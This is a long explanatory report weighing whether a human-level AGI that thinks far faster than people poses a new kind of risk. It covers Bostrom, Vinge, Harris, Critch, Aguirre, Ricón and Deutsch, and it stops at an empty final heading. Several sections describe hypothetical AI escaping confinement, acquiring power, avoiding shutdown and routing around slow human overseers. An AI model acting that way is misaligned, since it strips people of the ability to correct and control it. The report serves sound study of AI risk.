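# Does an AGI That Thinks Much Faster Than Humans Pose a New Kind of Risk?

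## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can do. This definition does not specify how fast the system works. An AGI might be no wiser than a good engineer and still do a year's worth of thinking in an hour. Some writers think such a system would be a new kind of danger, one that no human has ever posed. Others compare it to an engineer with a very good computer, who is formidable to people without computers but manageable for everyone else.

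Both descriptions fit the same machine, so the dispute has to be settled by working out what thinking faster lets the machine do and what would make a risk new rather than just larger, not by examining the machine more closely.

### Speed and how to measure it

Speed was part of the idea of AGI from the beginning. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper in which Mark Gubrud described systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". Shane Legg independently coined the term again in 2001 for a book whose definition included self-control, problem solving and learning, but not speed.

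Later definitions still differ on whether to include speed. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) describe AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They count speed as one of ten equally weighted components and test it with simple tasks such as reading, copying text and reacting to a signal. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind leave speed out of their list of ten faculties because it depends on hardware and network connections as well as on thinking, but they want testers to measure it across all ten. Treating speed and ability separately makes it possible to hold ability at the human level and ask what changes as speed alone increases.

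The speed-up factor, *s*, is how many times faster than a person a system completes the same thinking. Clock time multiplied by *s* gives subjective time, which is how long a human would need to do the thinking the system does. A year has 8,760 hours, so a machine that does a year of thinking in an hour has an *s* of 8,760. Response time is the time people need to notice an event, understand it, decide and act. Multiplying it by *s* gives the thinking time a system has before anyone intervenes. If a human team responds in ten minutes, a fast system has the following amounts of thinking time.

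| Speed-up factor *s* | Subjective time in one clock hour | Subjective time in a ten-minute human response |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 hours | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 100 | about 4 days | about 17 hours |
| 10,000 | about 14 months | about 10 weeks |
| 1,000,000 | about 114 years | about 19 years |

The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes life at such factors in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that Milan (2024) reprints in *On the potential of superfast minds*. Bostrom's example is a detailed software copy of a human brain. At 10,000 times human speed it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A friend's dropped teacup would appear to take several hours to reach the carpet. (For a fall of one metre the figure is closer to an hour and a quarter, but the point survives.)

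Quoted speed-up factors don't all include the same things. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a 2025 forum post, imagines AI researchers who work 50 times faster than humans, and a factor of three in that figure comes from working around the clock. The post also shows why *s* measures thinking speed rather than results. It compares imaginary companies with equal total computing power. One has 4,000 staff and a year to work, and another has 200,000 staff, all of the highest calibre, who get 50 years of subjective time in the same calendar year. The author's best guess is that the second company would make progress about 20 times as fast, even though its workers are 50 times faster and 50 times more numerous. That is a guess about a thought experiment, but few people on either side of the dispute would expect results to rise in proportion to *s*.

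### Tools, agents and people with tools

A tool is a device or program that extends what a person can do and acts only to serve that person's aims. An agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) gives an example from finance, where a language model can explain investment strategies, while an agent can carry out the trades. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) adopts Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definition of agents as systems that take complex, goal-directed actions across several domains with limited external control.

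The word "limited" makes the boundary gradual. Some products can fall on either side of it, since *How are AI agents used?* attributes an agent's autonomy to how people configure it rather than to the equipment it has. The same model can answer one question and wait for the next, or work through a long task from a single instruction. The word "tool" can also mislead. Engineers use it for the software through which an agent acts, such as a program that fetches a web page, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) follows that usage. A tool in this sense may serve an agent's goal without a person directing each step.

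A "person with tools" means a human equipped with the best non-agent technology of the day, including AI. This report always compares a fast AGI with such a person. Burnell and colleagues note that testing an AI system together with all its built-in software has an awkward result, like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. This is a drawback when measuring intelligence, but a comparison of risks should include tools, because a person who intends harm, or who tries to prevent it, will certainly use them.

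### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom uses "superintelligence" for intellects that greatly outperform the best human minds across many general domains, and chapter 3 of his 2014 book distinguishes three forms of it. *Superintelligence 5*, a post written for an online reading group on the book, compares them to the ways a baker can improve, which are baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones.

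A speed superintelligence is a system that can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom uses "much" to mean several orders of magnitude, so a system with an *s* of 10 would not qualify. The baker, for example, has ordinary skill but finishes a day's mixing and icing in a minute. The cake still needs its hour in the oven, so the oven is a bottleneck, a step that faster thinking does not shorten.

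Collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any present system. A chain of bakeries is a small-scale analogue, since it can fill orders that no single baker could. Bostrom's example is a planet with a million times Earth's population. If one Newton or Einstein appears for every ten billion people, 700,000 of them would be alive there at once. A reader of *Superintelligence 5* doubted that genius scales with population in this way, noting that Europe produced Newton with a small fraction of its present population and that the number of celebrated discoveries has not grown along with the number of scientists. Another reader replied that earlier scientists had already made the easiest discoveries, but neither reader had data that could decide between the explanations.

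Quality superintelligence is a system at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much smarter. In the bakery, this is a pastry chef whose work a thousand ordinary bakers could not match, however long they spent. Bostrom suggests that the gap in intelligence between such a system and people is at least as wide as the one between people and chimpanzees.

Bostrom uses the term direct reach for what each of the three forms of superintelligence can do as it stands. Speed superintelligence does best at long series of steps that must follow one another. Collective superintelligence does best at work that divides into parts or needs many points of view. Quality superintelligence is in a loose sense the most capable, because it could solve problems that are for practical purposes beyond the others. The three have equal indirect reach, because any one of them could, given time, develop the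 technology to create the others. Bostrom says present-day humanity has the same indirect reach, assuming people eventually build some form of superintelligence, but he expects that any of the three forms would develop that technology sooner than people would.

If Bostrom is right about indirect reach, an engineer that begins with only an advantage in speed might not stay that way, since it could spend its subjective centuries designing a better mind. But his claim doesn't include a timetable, and the design work might need experiments and computer chips that take as long as usual.

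### Serial and parallel thinking

Thinking is serial when each step needs the result of the last, and parallel when many minds can work on separate parts at once. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference with Sudoku. Helpers save time on an easy puzzle because they can fill many blanks independently, but in a hard puzzle each blank depends on others, so helpers mostly wait. Extra people can therefore finish a stack of easy puzzles sooner, but not a single hard puzzle that takes the same total work.

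Liu and colleagues take their exact definition from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. It uses circuits that solve a problem in layers, with all the logic gates in a layer working at once. A problem is parallel if such circuits can solve it at size *N* with a number of layers that grows no faster than a power of log *N* and a width that grows no faster than a power of *N*. Otherwise, it is inherently serial. Theorists widely believe, though no one has proved, that some problems an ordinary computer can solve efficiently are inherently serial. The definition concerns the general case, but in practice many instances have shortcuts, and an approximate answer is often good enough.

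Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the best that extra workers can achieve. If *n* workers can share a fraction *p* of a job and must do the rest step by step, they finish it

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

times sooner than one worker. Take a ten-day job of which nine days' work is shareable. Ten workers need 1.9 days, a gain of about 5.3 times. A million workers still need a full day. One worker with an *s* of 10 also needs a day, and one with an *s* of 100 needs a tenth of a day, which no crowd working at ordinary speed can match.

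Even the formula overstates what large groups can do, because it leaves out the time people spend talking. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), the software engineer Frederick Brooks observed that bearing a child takes nine months no matter how many women are assigned to it, and that when workers have to communicate, this adds to the work. The number of pairs who might need to talk rises from 45 in a group of ten to 4,950 in a group of a hundred.

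Teams of AI agents have the same problem. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had between one and 32 agents build web applications such as an online shop and a library catalogue. The average amount of text each agent processed fell as teams grew to about eight members, then rose. This does not show that eight agents built the best software or finished soonest. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured performance across 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. On financial analysis, which is easy to divide, the best teams did 80.8 percent better than a single agent. On planning, where each step constrains the next, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 percent. Some of that loss comes from the study's design rather than from teamwork, because teams and single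 agents had the same total computing budget and each team member therefore had less computing to use.

Research is also hard to speed up by adding researchers. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that two teams that discover the same thing have made only one discovery, whereas two factories making the same robot produce twice as many robots. Today's engineers, however many there were, could not double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test each improvement before the next round. Trammell expects AI researchers to coordinate more easily than humans, since copies can start with identical knowledge, but thinks this raises the limit on how many can usefully work at once without removing it.

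Speed is therefore more versatile than extra people. *Superintelligence 5* notes that a person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner. Ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one person would. The group's main remaining advantage is that its members know different things and try different approaches.

### Three tests for a new kind of risk

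A risk is qualitatively new if it differs in kind from the risks that people with tools pose. Three tests make this definition precise enough to debate.

The test of results is whether the system can reach results that no group of people with tools could reach in the time available. The time limit matters because a speed superintelligence, by definition, does only what a human mind can do, so people with no deadline would get there too. With a deadline, a difference in speed can become a difference in outcome. For example, a treatment that takes ten years to develop is no help in an epidemic that lasts one year. The strongest cases will involve serial work, because a group can speed up parallel work by recruiting more people.

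The test of response is whether safeguards that rely on human response time stop working. Such safeguards include a bank clerk who queries a strange transfer and an operator ready to press the off switch. Organisations seldom respond faster than their members. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of a shop employee who can confront a thief as quickly as anyone could, while the company has to do its share of the thinking months beforehand.

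The test of aims is whether the advantage belongs to something with aims of its own, so that people cannot simply use it for theirs. A faster calculator benefits anyone who buys one, including the first buyer's rivals and potential victims. An agent's speed serves the agent's goal, and people benefit from it only to the extent that they share that goal.

A risk can meet one test and fail another. A ballistic missile leaves its targets only minutes to respond, which defeats many safeguards, but it has no aims, and any state with enough money and engineers can acquire one. An ordinary criminal has aims but acts at human speed.

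### Ability, danger and the main answers

The test of results measures ability, which alone does not make a system dangerous. Burnell and colleagues separate what a system can do from what it will tend to do, which includes how readily it takes risks and how well its values match those of people. Danger also depends on access. A system that controls a power grid has many more direct ways to cause harm than a far more capable one that can only print text for one reader. Someone who argues from "it would out-think us" to "it would endanger us" therefore also needs to explain what the system would aim to do and what it would have access to.

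One view is that speed by itself creates a new danger. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge illustrates this with a captive who thinks far faster than the captors. A contrary view is that a fast AGI resembles a person with better tools. The physicist David Deutsch supports this view by calling people universal explainers, beings that can in principle understand anything understandable. A third view is that experiments, shipments, votes and similar bottlenecks would slow a fast thinker to nearly the ordinary pace of events. A fourth is that the danger lies in the gap between machine speed and human response time. A safeguard could fail because people respond too slowly, even if the machine had no ability that people lack.

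## The case that speed alone makes a new danger

People who think speed alone would make an AGI dangerous usually grant that it might be no smarter than a person. They ask what an ordinary mind could do if it had far more time to think than everyone around it.

### Vinge's fast captive

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) replied that confinement was "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in their homes, with only a limited data connection to masters who think a million times more slowly. He thought the captive would almost certainly find a way to escape over a period of years.

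The captive doesn't need special talent if it can spend years on one problem while the masters have hardly begun to think about it. When *s* is 1,000,000, a year for the captive lasts about 32 seconds for the masters, so the captive can plan for ten years in just over five minutes of their time. Vinge described no method of escape, and the example doesn't depend on one. Unlike ordinary guards, the masters have much less time to think about the prison than their captive does.

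Vinge called this kind of fast thinking "weak superhumanity", which closely matches what Bostrom later called speed superintelligence. Vinge used "strong superhumanity" for a mind that is more than a sped-up human mind. He thought this was the better guide to the future, because he doubted that even a thousand years of fast thinking would give a dog any human insight.

Vinge also expected a weakly superhuman mind to "burn out in a few weeks of outside time". Three weeks at a million times human speed is about 57,000 years. Elsewhere, while discussing immortality, he guessed that a mind of fixed capacity would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, an age the captive would reach in a day or two of outside time. If he was right, very long stretches of subjective time may be less useful than their length suggests, although a captive who needs only ten years to escape would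 be out long before then.

The example also assumes that the captive wants to leave. Vinge did not need to argue for this, because readers who imagine themselves in the house would want to leave too. A mind content to stay could spend the same years on whatever its masters asked for.

### A week of machine time

In one week, a machine with an *s* of 100 does 100 weeks of thinking, or about 1.9 years. With an *s* of 1,000,000, it does about 19,000 years of thinking in the same week.

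| Speed-up factor *s* | Clock time for one subjective year | Subjective time in one week | Subjective time in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 5 weeks | 10 weeks | 5 years |
| 100 | about 3.7 days | 1.9 years | 50 years |
| 10,000 | about 53 minutes | about 190 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000,000 | about 32 seconds | about 19,000 years | 500,000 years |
| 10,000,000 | about 3 seconds | about 190,000 years | 5 million years |

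The neuroscientist and author Sam Harris popularized the figures for a millionfold speedup in his 2016 TED talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* He imagined an AI no smarter than an average team of researchers at Stanford or MIT. Because electronic circuits work about a million times faster than biochemical ones, he said, the AI should think about a million times faster than its builders. It would do 20,000 years of human-level intellectual work in a week, and Harris doubted that people could understand such a mind, let alone constrain it.

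His 20,000 years is the table's 19,000, rounded up. If anything, the figure is low, because it assumes the human researcher works nonstop, as the machine does. A researcher who works 40 of the 168 hours in a week would need about 80,000 years.

The step before the multiplication is less secure, because a mind may not be as fast as its circuits if a single thought takes many more operations on a chip than in a brain. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares allow for this in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suppose that a chip needs a thousand transistor operations to do the work of one firing neuron, and they still arrive at a mind 10,000 times faster than a human one, though they don't mean the comparison as a prediction. At that speed, Harris's week would contain about 190 years of work, which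 is still several research careers.

The strongest part of Harris's example is that the team does its 20,000 years of work in sequence. On problems where each step depends on the one before, people could not catch up by hiring a million teams.

Harris drew two dangers from the same arithmetic. One was that a machine so much more competent than people could destroy them through "the slightest divergence" between its goals and theirs. The other arises even if the machine does exactly what its owners intend. A company or country six months ahead of its rivals would be 500,000 years ahead in subjective time, and Harris feared that even a rumour of such a lead could provoke a violent response. An obedient machine might pass the test of results, but it would fail the test of aims because the aims, and much of the danger, would come from people.

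### People who look like plants

Over about 12 years of arguing that AI could threaten human survival, the AI researcher Andrew Critch found that people often asked for a single story of how things would go wrong. When they heard one, they thought of a way to prevent it and stopped worrying until someone told them another. Critch began to open with the speed argument instead, because he thought it applied to a wide variety of stories.

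Critch started from the claim that transistors can switch about ten million times faster than brain cells can fire, so digital minds might eventually run ten million times faster than people. To minds that fast, people would look as still as plants or rocks. He then showed a slow-motion video in which people barely move as a train comes to a halt. He put the slowdown at around 100 times, but it may have been nearer 26 if the camera recorded 1,300 frames per second and the video plays at 50. At ten million times, one second of human movement would seem to last almost four months. The video therefore illustrates a modest speed advantage better than the extreme one in his argument, though even the modest one makes people look nearly frozen.

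Critch asked his listeners to picture a year in which AI systems worldwide decide and act ten million times faster than humans, which amounts to ten million subjective years. He said the speed gap would exist whether one central AI was in charge or an economy of them. His argument is therefore broader than accounts of AI risk in which one system must first overtake the others. It does not settle whether fast AI systems with different owners would restrain one another. It also adds the assumption that actions would speed up along with decisions, although a delivery van does not drive faster because its dispatcher thinks faster.

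Critch tried the argument on about 30 people and showed the video to about half of them. Everyone seemed more thoughtful after he compared people to plants, and those who saw the video also seemed to spend considerably more time coming up with their own ideas about what could go wrong. But Critch judged the reactions himself while trying to persuade them, and he did not describe any random assignment or scoring. At most, the trial suggests that the video holds people's attention. It cannot show that they reached a more accurate view of the risk. Critch also accepted that speed is neither necessary nor sufficient for danger.

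The argument that people would be in danger because they would look like plants to a much faster AGI relies on how people treat plants. Critch pointed out that human civilization shows little regard for plants, wildlife or insects. But a gardener lives much faster than a rose bush and still looks after it, so the difference in speed does not determine how the faster party will behave.

### Taking orders from a fern

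The physicist Anthony Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asks readers to imagine being a new AGI, loyally committed to doing what its creator wants. The creator is a potted fern. It may have left some detailed notes, and the AGI can ask it one question a week. The AGI will have to make many judgement calls on its own, and Aguirre doubts that the fern is in control in any meaningful sense, however good the AGI's intentions.

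The AGI's wait between answers grows with *s*. At 100 times human speed, it would make its own decisions for nearly two years of thinking time before the next answer came. At a million times, it would do so for 19,000 years. Its instructions could be out of date long before then, even if it had followed all of them.

A fern differs from a person in more than speed, though, since it could not understand the answer to any question it asked. Aguirre separates speed from understanding in Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* (2025). He first describes the chief executive of a large company who can't follow everything but can understand the broad picture and make decisions. He then changes only the speed, so that everyone else in the company works 100 times as fast as the executive, and asks whether the executive could still keep up.

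Aguirre adds complexity only afterwards, when he imagines a fern in charge of General Motors. He argues that even if the company's bylaws required it to do what the fern wanted, the word "control" would not apply. He supports this with Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from the study of control systems. In his rough version, a controller needs as many knobs and dials as the thing it controls has ways to vary.

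A chain of overseers, each a little more capable than the last, may not be enough to bridge such a gap. Aguirre imagines the fern charming a first-grader, who writes instructions for a second-grader, and so on up to the head of General Motors. Even if each link seemed to work, the company would do what the fern wanted only as far as its leaders and shareholders happened to care about ferns and children. This objection applies more to gaps in ability than to gaps in speed. If the overseers were equally able and each was somewhat faster than the last, the chain would lose less of the original intent, because each overseer could at least understand the instructions.

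In a later paper, *Control Inversion*, Aguirre made the slow executive run at one-fiftieth of the company's speed. Jack Clark, who works at the AI company Anthropic, describes the example in *Import AI 435*, a newsletter on AI research, and found it "quite persuasive" (Clark, 2025). In his account, while the executive sleeps for eight hours, the company gets through 400 hours, or ten ordinary working weeks. Its staff mean well, but they can't keep stopping for someone so slow and so often absent, so they develop procedures for working around the executive.

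Companies offer some evidence against this view. A board that meets only a few times a year can still direct a firm, because it can set goals, inspect the accounts and dismiss the managers. But those managers think and act at the same speed as the board and the courts. If they had centuries between meetings, they could change the firm beyond recognition before anyone inspected it.

Aguirre accepts that there is a case that people could manage an autonomous AGI of expert ability, because they already more or less manage large numbers of clever people. He mainly fears that AGI would not stay at that level. He sees speed as one part of the gap between AGI and humans, along with complexity and depth of thought.

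### Danger without exotic technology

José Luis Ricón, who writes the blog Nintil, tried to find out how much of the danger would remain without the more speculative parts of the usual AI risk scenarios. In *Set Sail For Fail?* (2022), he divided the standard argument for AI risk into three steps: people will develop AGI, its goals will bring it into competition with them for resources, and it will win. He found that writers often asserted the last step without much detail, or supported it by appealing to advanced nanotechnology, an AI that rapidly redesigns itself, or superhuman powers of manipulation.

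Ricón considered an AGI that could not persuade people any better than the most skilled human con artist, could not improve itself much, and could not make discoveries that would radically increase its power. It still had fast reactions, perfect memory of public information, and the ability to form plans too complex for people to work out in a reasonable time. He concluded that "there's plenty of risk just with these".

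To show why, he imagined a company like Google whose employees can share thoughts directly, remember as much as they like, and think 100 times faster than other people. He believed such a company, given enough time, could threaten human survival. His speed-up is 10,000 times smaller than Harris's, so the case doesn't need an extreme value of *s*, but it does depend on more than speed. Direct sharing of thoughts removes the meetings and misunderstandings that limit large groups, and unlimited memory lets each employee draw on everything the company knows.

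The writer Holden Karnofsky had made a similar case based on the number of AIs rather than their speed. He estimated that the computers used to create a human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. Ricón thought this ignored computer memory. The chips he assumed had trained GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could hold only about 90 copies at once. Better engineering might raise that number, but he thought even a single system with speed, memory and planning ability could be dangerous on its own.

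Ricón assumed that the AGI's goal was to make Earth uninhabitable, so that he could study the contest separately from the question of why it would start. Without nanotechnology, the AGI would need either human cooperation or many general-purpose robots, and he doubted that anyone could design good robots without trial and error. An AGI running in a small data centre in the Amazon jungle would be harmless however fast it thought. He therefore recommended that, besides making AI safer, people make society harder to attack through better biosecurity and cybersecurity and through coordination among the owners of large computing centres.

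### The argument in steps

These writers disagree about how fast an AGI would be and what else it would need, but most of their reasoning fits one argument.

1. People can build an AGI that thinks about as well as a capable person. (Assumed here.)
2. The AGI will have a large speed-up factor. (Contested.)
3. In any period of clock time, it will therefore do *s* times as much thinking as one person. (This follows from the definition of *s*.)
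4. Extra thinking time converts into power over events. (Contested.)
5. People, even with the best tools, cannot match that power in the time available. (Contested.)
6. The AGI's aims conflict with those of people. (Contested.)
7. The AGI therefore endangers people in a way that no person with tools could.

The claim that people can't keep up depends on the size of *s*. At 100 times human speed, the AGI does less than two years of human thinking in a week, and a large organisation might do much of the same work by dividing it up. At a million times, no organisation could do so on a serial problem. The writers' own figures for *s* range widely, from 50 to ten million.

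Whether more thinking time gives an agent more power depends on the task. Ricón's extreme example is a fair coin, which no amount of thought helps anyone predict. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) used simulations to compare a superintelligent agent with an ordinary one. On an easy task, the superintelligent agent finished only 1.8 times as fast, because the ordinary agent also found useful actions quickly. On a version with 75 percent noise, which produced many unproductive leads, it finished 7.5 times as fast. The superintelligent agent's own time hardly changed, from 12 steps to 13, while the ratios imply that the ordinary agent's time rose from about 22 steps to about 98.

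The superintelligent agent in these simulations was better at choosing what to try, which is different from thinking faster. The result still bears on speed, since a fast thinker might use its extra time to choose better. Even with perfect choices, it would have a dozen or so steps to carry out, and it would gain little if each step took a fixed amount of clock time. In the simulations, chokepoints also hurt the superintelligent agent more than one that acted at random. This can happen even when the delay is the same for both agents. If a delay added ten steps to each agent's total on the noisy task, the superintelligent agent's advantage would fall from 7.5 times to about 4.7.

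David Deutsch likens a fast AGI to a person with better tools. He argues that people could match it because the same technology would speed up human thought. Ricón replies that the human brain would remain a bottleneck however good the hardware around it became. He raises a related objection to the blogger Curtis Yarvin, who asked whether a supervillain could take over the world with the help of a superintelligence that could only give advice. Ricón thinks this is the wrong test because a person has to carry out a plan at human speed and coordinate with other people, while an AGI acting on its own plan can avoid much of that delay and coordination. If he is right, an AGI that acts on its own has an advantage that a person using it as a tool would not fully share.

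Speed gives no reason to think that an AGI's aims would conflict with those of people. Raising *s* from 100 to 1,000,000 changes how soon a system reaches its goal, but not the goal itself. Aguirre argues for conflict separately, saying that even a neutral goal, such as making a lot of money, gives a capable system reasons to acquire power and avoid being shut down. That reasoning would apply to a slow system too, though people would have longer to notice the problem and correct it.

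The fern example does not require any conflict between the AGI's aims and people's, but it supports only the weaker conclusion that people could lose control of an AGI that wished them well. Whether they came to harm would then depend on the AGI's judgement, which could be poor however fast it thought.

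## The case that a fast AGI is like a person with better tools

Deutsch, who founded the theory of quantum computing, accepts that an AGI could run on faster hardware than a brain but denies that this would make it a new kind of danger. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he calls the worry about ever better hardware "a fallacy, since human thought will be accelerated by the same technology". He still believed that AGIs would pose no greater risk than humans when Reuben Adams interviewed him in February 2026 for *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk*. Adams found this view puzzling.

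In Deutsch's version of the comparison, the AGI is the person and the fast hardware is the tool. He argues that brains and computers can run the same programs, so they can differ only in speed and memory. People can therefore understand, in principle, anything an AGI can, and whatever makes the AGI think faster can make people think faster too. On this view, an AGI would be another person, with the same range of understanding and capacity for harm as other people. Critics have attacked every part of this argument, but its conclusion about speed depends most on the claim that people can use the same hardware.

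### Brains as universal computers

A universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given the right program and enough time and memory. Deutsch told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *David Deutsch* (2022), that brains are universal computers, so hardware limits a person only in speed and memory. He argues that a machine could do the job of any part of the brain, even if love or mathematical insight needs a special one. Such a part would affect the rest of the brain only through electrical signals and chemicals, so a device could replace it by working out which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust.

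People who fear a fast AGI seldom dispute this, since they too expect chips to do what brains do. But two universal computers can perform very differently in practice. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, hosted by Joseph Walker, Deutsch pointed out to Pinker, a psychologist, that the computer in his washing machine is universal. Pinker replied that anyone would be ill-advised to play video games on it, and Deutsch agreed that a modern game needs a powerful graphics chip. With enough memory, the washing machine's chip could run the game too, but too slowly to play.

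Deutsch acknowledges limits of this kind. He gave Patel the example of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of places. Some versions would take longer than the age of the universe to solve. He also told Sam Harris, in *Surviving the Cosmos* (2016), that the speed of light doesn't stop people from reaching the nearest star, only from reaching it within a year. The test of results always has a deadline, so people who could run every program an AGI runs might still fail to match its results in time.

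### People as universal explainers

Deutsch also needs his claim that people are universal explainers, who can in principle understand any idea, because even a washing machine's computer is universal, and it understands nothing. Unlike that computer, people can create new explanations. An AGI could do this too, but Deutsch thinks there is no higher level for it to reach. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that there is one. He suggests that extraterrestrials might understand something that people never could, just as people can understand quantum mechanics and apes can't. Deutsch replies that if special hardware gave the extraterrestrials this ability, people could add a device that did the same thing.

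Patel doubted that all people are universal explainers. He cited a literacy survey that put 21 to 24 percent of Americans in the lowest band, where people struggle with tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip, and asked whether those people could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch blamed their difficulties on software, by which he mostly meant the ideas and habits people acquire from their culture. Patel pointed out that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families have a correlation of 0.8, about the same as when people take the test on two different days. Deutsch suggested, without evidence, that the cause might be something nobody had measured, such as how well adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half. As Patel said, adoptive parents would then have to respond reliably to a trait without noticing it, and researchers would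 have to have missed it too.

Animals are also a problem for the theory. Patel described a cat that climbs onto a countertop and jumps at a door handle, having never seen another cat do it. Deutsch attributed this to sophisticated inborn programs and said that a cat still can't tell a story. Patel wrote in the summary of an essay against Deutsch's view of AI that the theory "cannot explain why some animals are smart and some humans are stupid".

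An argument about speed alone doesn't need to settle this dispute, because it assumes that the AGI has only human ability. Deutsch's own examples are a bigger problem for his view. Brett Hall, who follows his work, would like to speak Mandarin. Deutsch said that nothing about Hall's brain prevents him from learning it, but that he never will because he doesn't want it enough to do the work. Deutsch also believes that prehistoric people had brains capable of science but made almost no progress for hundreds of thousands of years, because their cultures suppressed new ideas. If people can leave a capacity unused for that long, being able to follow a fast AGI doesn't mean they would follow it in time. But a fast AGI with bad intellectual habits could stagnate too, making no progress over thousands of subjective years.

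### Sharing the faster hardware

Deutsch told Patel that if someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use "that very computer or that very technology" to think just as fast. He sees this as continuing a very old process in which language let several people work on one problem, writing extended memory, and computers took over much of the routine work. Brain implants would come next. He told Harris that if an alien wanted to teach people a one-terabyte idea and a brain could hold only 100 gigabytes, people could in principle enlarge their memories to fit it.

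A pencil lets a person finish a sum they otherwise couldn't, because they no longer have to hold every step in mind, but it doesn't make their neurons fire faster. Similarly, modern people get more done than medieval people did, though their brains are much the same. The long history of tools is good evidence that people can keep getting more done, but much weaker evidence about whether they can speed up thinking itself.

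In *Here Be Dragons* (2016), the mathematician Olle Häggström objected to Deutsch's claim in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that humans and AIs will always be equal "in every important sense". He argued that even if people could eventually understand everything, they have plenty of shortcomings "here and now", and an army of robots could exterminate them before they overcame any. Humans and AIs would then surely be unequal in one important sense, military power. In the comments under his blog post *Scott Aaronson on AI safety* (2022), Häggström wrote that, by Deutsch's reasoning, he himself could not possibly lose at chess to Magnus Carlsen, because he is a universal explainer.

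An anonymous commenter replied that Deutsch had never argued that robots couldn't wipe out humanity. That is correct, and Deutsch told Harris plainly that nothing guarantees human survival. The chess example still counts against "every important sense", but it also suggests an answer that neither of them gave. Häggström could easily beat Carlsen if he were allowed to use a chess program on his phone, even though he wouldn't think any faster and might not understand the moves. A tool that does what its user wants can close the gap in results without narrowing the gap in thinking.

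The same commenter quoted a claim from the website of Elliot Temple, a writer who defends Deutsch's views, that an AGI with a processor 1,000 times as powerful as a brain would be "very roughly as good as having 1000 people work on something". A thousand people is a medium-sized company, which is not frightening. The comparison is reasonable for work that people can divide. But if the extra power all went into speed, the AGI could do 19 years of serial work in a week, which no number of people could match.

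### How long people might lag behind

The claim that people can speed up their thinking doesn't include a date by which they could do it. Harris described to Deutsch a version of his millionfold speed-up in which artificial teenagers, no more intelligent than their parents, do 20,000 years of scheming in a week. Deutsch replied that they would first have done 10,000 years of thinking, and before that 5,000. At some point they would have done only one year, and would want to take people along with them. If the teenagers were just five years ahead, people could adopt their better ideas and talk them out of the worse ones.

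At that speed, the teenagers would be one year ahead after 32 seconds and five years ahead in under three minutes. Harris objected that all this could happen in minutes or hours. Deutsch then gave a different answer, that slower technology would come first. He said it would take years to produce the same divergence and would consist of brain add-ons that people could use too. This is a much better reply, because it concerns successive generations of machines, some of them slow enough for people to argue with. An AGI only ten times faster than people, for example, would need six months to get five years ahead.

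But the slower generations would have to last long enough for people to use them. Going from human speed to a million times human speed takes about 20 doublings. If each doubling took two years, people would have 40 years to adapt, but if each took a month, they would have only 20 months. Deutsch gives no reason to expect the longer schedule. People would also need to upgrade themselves at every stage. A company can install new software on thousands of machines overnight, but surgeons would have to fit implants one patient at a time. Until people caught up, a fast AGI could solve serial problems before they could.

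Harris also worried about the order of inventions. Building a superhuman AI might be easier than understanding the brain well enough to connect it to one, in which case people might need the AI's help to design the implants. Deutsch thought this "a bit implausible". His 2019 essay gives some idea why. He suggests there that digital immortality for humans might arrive "perhaps sooner than AGI". If people could live as software before anyone built an AGI, they could run on the same fast chips from the start. But he mentions this only in passing and doesn't explain why he expects that order.

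Deutsch then supposed, for the sake of argument, that the timing did go badly. He compared the result to the values of humanity's descendants 20,000 years from now, which people today might find alien or even horrible. Harris thought his own scenario was worse because it would happen to people alive at the time, and an AI might want the atoms in their bodies for something else.

One of Deutsch's own examples involves people who had too little time to adapt. In TNO's *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022), an interview by a Dutch research organisation, he said that an early steam locomotive killed a member of parliament at a public demonstration. People weren't used to anything that fast, although it was doing only about 24 kilometres an hour. Deutsch was comparing trains with ordinary AI, which he thinks people will learn to trust after a period of careful supervision.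 People did learn to live with trains, but they had decades to do it, and trains could only go where there were tracks.

### Speeding up a brain

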